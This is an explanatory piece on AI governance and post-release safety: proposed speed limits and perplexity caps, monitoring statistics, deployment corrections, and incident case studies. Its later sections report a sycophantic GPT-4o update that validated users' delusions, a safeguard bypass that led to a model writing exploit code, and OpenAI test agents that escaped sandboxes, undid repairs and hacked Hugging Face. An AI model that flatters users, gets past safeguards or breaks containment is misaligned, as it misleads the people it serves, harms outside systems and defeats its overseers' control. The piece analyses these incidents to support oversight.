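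Anthropic earlier supported transparency laws because it thought the risks were not yet clear enough for more precise rules. The Decoder reports that Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough, and cites the disruption that Claude Mythos Preview caused in cybersecurity. His argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is partly about speed. It contrasts slow political institutions with models that took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

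His November essay sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of development. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and authorities could block a release that posed unacceptable risks.

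This would move the final decision to the authorities, who would need the same assumptions as a developer's release team. They would have to define an unacceptable risk, judge whether test results carry over to real use, and estimate how many people would use the model. thezvi points out that the leading companies already test their models and invite outsiders to do so, and doubts that requiring this would achieve much unless a bad result had definite consequences. He also worries that a company could write a risk assessment that satisfies the rules but reveals little. Other critics fear that strict rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards.

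A more specific proposal, the speed limit, would have developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to help build later ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, which Amodei calls an experiment that may grow longer. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

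Two weeks is enough for the automated tests that the AI Security Institute described, but its most thorough tests take several weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow for both and leave some time to respond to the results.

The wait may slow progress less than it seems to. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might improve once it does its own research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, by 126 days. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

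The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the new model would make research 20% faster, researchers using the old one during a 60-day wait do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the company loses only ten days. These delays add up over several generations of models, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in his September essay. A straight line through their two results implies that a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, though this is a rough guess based on a very uncertain forecast.

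Amodei also wants to keep a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. According to The Straits Times, he thinks even a limited wait achieves this. Someone who accepts the estimate of 126 days could still favour the rule because it gives evaluators a chance to find a serious fault before the model influences the next one.

The rule also needs a definition of "significantly more capable". If the rule applied only to improvements of 20% or more, a developer could make ten improvements of 5% each and end up with a model 63% better without ever having to wait. An inspector would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, and check that nobody was using the new model for research during its waiting period. The inspector could check for such use in company logs, if they could see all of them.

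### Pachocki's shared limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November 2026. Developers would agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they had better ways to understand and monitor them. As a common scale he suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

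*log-perplexity = −average of log p*

A lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports what OpenAI saw as its scores fell:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
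|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason productively in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known; Pachocki expects new abilities |

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so it is difficult to choose the first limit. An agreement to stop at 0.70 would help only if the danger that worries people appears below 0.70, and OpenAI says it may not be testing for the abilities it expects there.

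Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose one model divides a text into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while another divides it into 1,100 and scores 0.90. The first has the lower, and therefore better, score per token, but its total over the text is 1,040, compared with 990 for the second, so the second predicts the text better. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters, but they would still have to agree on a text that none of them had used in training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI raised the problem of comparing laboratories' scores, and that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

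A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki acknowledging that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity score. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all the progress in that period. Pachocki proposes combining it with other measurements but has not specified them. Perplexity may still be a better basis for a limit than the computing power used in training, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power.

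The agreement would also need to define what safety progress would let developers go further. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Sam Altman has endorsed the idea, but OpenAI has not named a first limit or a date.

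Pachocki's proposal depends on rivals trusting one another to stop. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a mathematical model of two firms racing towards a disaster. When trust is low, the firms always race until the disaster happens. When trust is medium, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Clark concludes that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their progress and have tools to verify it. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could supply some of that information if the companies let them measure each new model's score on the same text and publish the result.

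## Revising the assumptions once the system is in use

Laws and frameworks mostly concern what a developer decides before a release. Once people are using the system, each entry in the assumption register becomes a forecast that the developer can check. The results may justify widening access or show that the developer has to withdraw some of it.

### Comparing forecasts with results

The comparison is fair only if the company measures the same way before and after release. Suppose the invented company's monitor catches half of all harmful outputs and flags 50 in a month. Engineers then improve it to catch 80%, and the next month it flags 80. The count has risen by 60%, although the model's behavior has not changed.

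A company that improves a monitor should also run the new version on stored records from before the change. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a review. The company improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight, ran them on records of past training, and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during one training run.

Williams and colleagues, who used the same graders before and after GPT-5.4's release, recommend that a team check three things: whether its list missed any important misbehaviour, whether each known misbehaviour became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones. A new misbehaviour means the search before release was too narrow. If a rate moved in the predicted direction but by the wrong amount, a wider safety margin may be enough.

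They also stated in advance that a new misbehaviour would count against their forecast only if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. A misbehaviour just below that level would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies, so a company that expects more use needs a lower threshold.

### Six weeks without a detection

After six weeks of the limited preview, the invented company has six million conversations, and its monitor has detected no harmful output. The monitor checks what the model writes before the filters act, so the company can compare the result with its original test. It catches about half of all harmful outputs, which makes the six million conversations worth three million perfectly monitored ones. The rule of three gives a new upper limit on the rate:

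*3 ÷ (6,000,000 × 0.5) = 1 in 1,000,000*

At general availability, with a billion conversations a week, that means up to about 1,000 harmful outputs a week, compared with up to 300,000 based on the original 10,000 test conversations.

The new limit holds only if later users resemble the early ones. Suppose 1% of the public's conversations come from a group that took no part in the preview, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those conversations. That group would add 1,000 harmful outputs a week that the preview could not have revealed.

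If the monitor had detected something, the estimates for general availability would be:

| Detections in six weeks | Best estimate per week | Upper limit per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 330 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,600 |

(The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for one detection is higher, about 1,900, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side instead of 5%.)

Detecting one serious failure raises the limit by little more than half, but the company then has to keep the preview at 100,000 users, because its gate requires a stage in which it notices none. It also has to assume that the monitor missed about one more failure.

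The team can learn more from the details of the failure than from the count. Suppose the assistant recommended an adult dose for a child after a long conversation about the parent's own prescription. The team searches the six million conversations for similar ones, finds 2,000, and has the model answer each ten times. If 40 of the 20,000 replies recommend an adult dose, the rate in such conversations is one in 500. That would mean about 670 failures a week at general availability, twice the estimate from the single detection. The team can test a repair on the same conversations within days. But if the repair could affect other behaviour, the company needs another six weeks of the preview to get back to a limit of 1,000.

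### Why a quiet period can mislead

The limit of 1,000 a week depends on an estimate that the monitor catches 50% of harmful outputs. If the company mixed 20 known harmful outputs into the traffic and the monitor caught ten, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the limit rises to about 1,850 a week. If the monitor catches only 1% of a certain kind of harm, the limit for that kind is 50,000. If it can't detect a kind of harm at all, six weeks without a detection provide no evidence about it, and the limit is still the 300,000 from the company's test.

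Finding nothing can even mean that the monitor is broken. Suppose the team initially thought there was a 10% chance of this. At the rate of harmful outputs predicted by a simulation, a working monitor should have detected about three by now, but the monitor has found none. If the prediction is right, a working monitor had only a 5% chance of finding nothing. The chance that the monitor is broken therefore rises to 69%, and the team should test it before admitting more users.

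Old evidence also becomes less useful when people start using the system differently. If a popular video at the start of the sixth week persuades people to ask the assistant about their prescriptions, only the last million conversations reflect the new use. Based on those conversations alone, the limit is 6,000 a week.

Sometimes the company causes the change. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a scenario in which a developer raises each user's hourly request limit after a long period of safe use. Programs that run the model in a loop, which had kept stopping at the old limit, become practical. People soon use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government and to search for trade secrets. The model has not changed, but the safe period was evidence only about its use under the old limit.

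### Triggers set in advance

A *trigger* is a result the company has agreed in advance to act on. People who have just launched a product have reasons to explain away bad news, and a trigger makes that harder. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, advise developers to set triggers, prepare tools for responding, and name the people who may decide before an incident occurs. They suggest automatic triggers where a failure could spread quickly or a company might be tempted to break a promise. People should also be able to act on their own judgement, because no list of triggers covers everything.

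The invented company might choose these:

| What it watches | Trigger | First response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests | More than 70 in a random 1,000 conversations | Admit no more users and recalculate the forecast | Head of testing |
| Filters | More than 40 of 200 known harmful outputs get through | Refer all sensitive questions to a helpline | Head of safeguards |
| Serious failures | One confirmed case | Hold the stage and block similar requests | Engineer on duty |
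| Attempts to get past the filters | Five times the usual number in an hour | Cap each user's requests | Automatic |
| The monitor | No working checks for an hour | Stop answering sensitive questions | Automatic |

Staff will learn to ignore a trigger that fires too often, so the company should work out how often each one would fire by chance. Suppose a trigger fires when a weekly sample of 1,000 conversations contains more than 70 sensitive ones. If 5% of all conversations are sensitive, it will fire about once in eight years. If 10% are, it will fire nearly every week.

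### Choosing a correction

O'Brien and colleagues divide the possible responses, which they call deployment corrections, into five kinds. For the invented assistant they might look like this:

| Correction | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block accounts that repeatedly attack the filters, or keep access only for approved pharmacists | Blocked people can open new accounts |
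| Limit how often people use it | Allow 20 requests an hour | The first harmful output still gets through |
| Restrict abilities | Filter out replies that name a dose | Users lose good answers too |
| Restrict uses | Turn off the ordering of medicines | The company has to know what customers use it for |
| Shut it down | Withdraw the model until outsiders have reviewed it | Everyone loses the service |

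Rollback is a milder form of the last option because users still have an earlier version. It helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. A developer that can't tell whether it does may have to withdraw several versions at once.

The choice depends on how long a narrow repair takes and what each option costs in the meantime. Suppose the company needs three days to build a new filter, the preview is worth $20,000 a day to its users, and the fault costs $5,000 a day. Leaving the assistant running would cost $15,000, and suspending it would cost $60,000. Returning to an earlier version that provides 80% of the benefit and lacks the fault would cost $12,000. If the team doesn't yet know the cause and the damage could plausibly reach $50,000 a day, leaving the assistant running could cost $150,000. Suspension is then the better choice if no safe earlier version exists.

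Shutting down a model becomes harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had existed long enough for many other products to rely on it. Suddenly shutting down a model that emergency services or energy companies use could endanger people. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers prepare substitutes for such customers and reserve the right to restrict access in their contracts. They also worry that a cautious company will lose customers to a less cautious one, and suggest regulation or industry standards as a remedy.

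None of these corrections works on a model whose weights have been published, because each depends on requests passing through computers that the developer controls. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

Published weights can also make corrections to other models less effective. In a second scenario from the same framework, attackers use a leaked model to find ways past a commercial model's filters faster than its developer can block them. The developer considers keeping the service open only to approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and withdraws the model completely.

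### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported users' delusions.

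Before launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the model because it gave more weight to the automated tests and the user comparison than to the testers' impressions.

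OpenAI had assumed that replies users like are good replies. It had made the same assumption in training, where it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also uses these ratings to compare old and new versions. A model that had learned to win approval could do well in such a comparison without giving better advice, so the good result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

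OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It then monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The correction was fast, but OpenAI had given the update to everyone before it began monitoring. If it had first paused the rollout at a small share of users, far fewer people would have received the bad advice.

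After the rollback, OpenAI changed what can block a launch. It had mostly used its tests for deception and *hallucination* (stating made-up facts) to track progress. It then committed to holding back a model for such problems, or for a bad personality, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. In 2026 OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

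Testers' vague unease can't decide every launch, though. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 23% chance of being bad. Most of the updates they dislike would be fine, so cancelling all of them would be wasteful, but 23% is high enough to justify spending a few days finding out what bothers them.

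### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce.

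The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A script that software developer Willison (2026) ran about once a minute received a normal reply at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time on 12 June, but its request at 6:59 failed.

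Anthropic said at launch that it expected people to find some ways past the safeguards, but an assumption about how others would respond to a minor bypass proved wrong. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This argument from marginal risk is strong if the tests were fair, although Anthropic wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic adds that government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. On this account, the episode reveals little about the quality of the safeguards. It does show that nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be before a model has to be withdrawn.

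Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The 99% figure applies to a technique that Anthropic's engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

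The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access on 1 July. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June. Anthropic had released that version only to a few trusted partners, so it was easier to decide who could have access. A developer that keeps a list of approved customers can restore access in steps. The invented company could add to its register the assumption that it can restrict access by country or customer within a day, and test that assumption with a drill.

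Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of such bypasses, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how much a bypass adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily people can obtain the method. The last score can rise suddenly if somebody posts the method online, so a rating needs an expiry date.

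For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is forming a team to watch for reports around the clock. It will also give government partners earlier access to some new models and their safeguards. These changes make a surprise less likely, but the severity scale is voluntary and wouldn't stop a government from acting on a bypass the companies had rated as minor.

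### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI relied on *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, to contain the agents it was testing. It ran its cybersecurity tests without the protections of its public products and without the monitors that read a model's reasoning. This would have mattered little if the sandboxes had kept the agents in. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test.

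Warnings had appeared weeks earlier, as the company's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) show:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents reaching the internet and an agent using an unauthorised message board | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents | Staff on duty let the evaluation continue |
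| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage | OpenAI opened a security incident, then rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | None |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None for eight days |
| 19 July | Another alert | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the decision to stop. OpenAI's staff responded quickly to the outage and a security fault on 5 July, but they repaired the service without revising the assumption that the sandbox would contain the agents. By 8 July, the agents had undone much of the repair.

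To outsiders, the period looked uneventful until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta announced that their own models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anyone who judged the safety of such tests before mid-July by the number of publicly known break-ins would have been badly misled.

OpenAI has since concluded that it "should not rely on sandboxing alone" for highly capable models. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

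Under the 30-minute rule for serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause an evaluation unless they can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. In June, they let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. The June alert was genuine, so if OpenAI had classed it as serious under this rule, staff would have had to pause the evaluation two weeks before the break-in. Help Net Security adds that OpenAI aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, so the pause would come about an hour after the first sign of trouble.

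A decision to stop also has to take effect, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI's central control handles this for research. Each job that runs agents needs an approved safety case, and the control checks that the job still has permission every time the job requests output from a model. OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because researchers change the code for individual jobs too often for a safeguard there to be dependable. If the control breaks down, it refuses all requests, which for research means losing some work. In a public product, the same design would cut off every user, including those who depend on the model in an emergency. OpenAI's public service has separate systems for taking models down.
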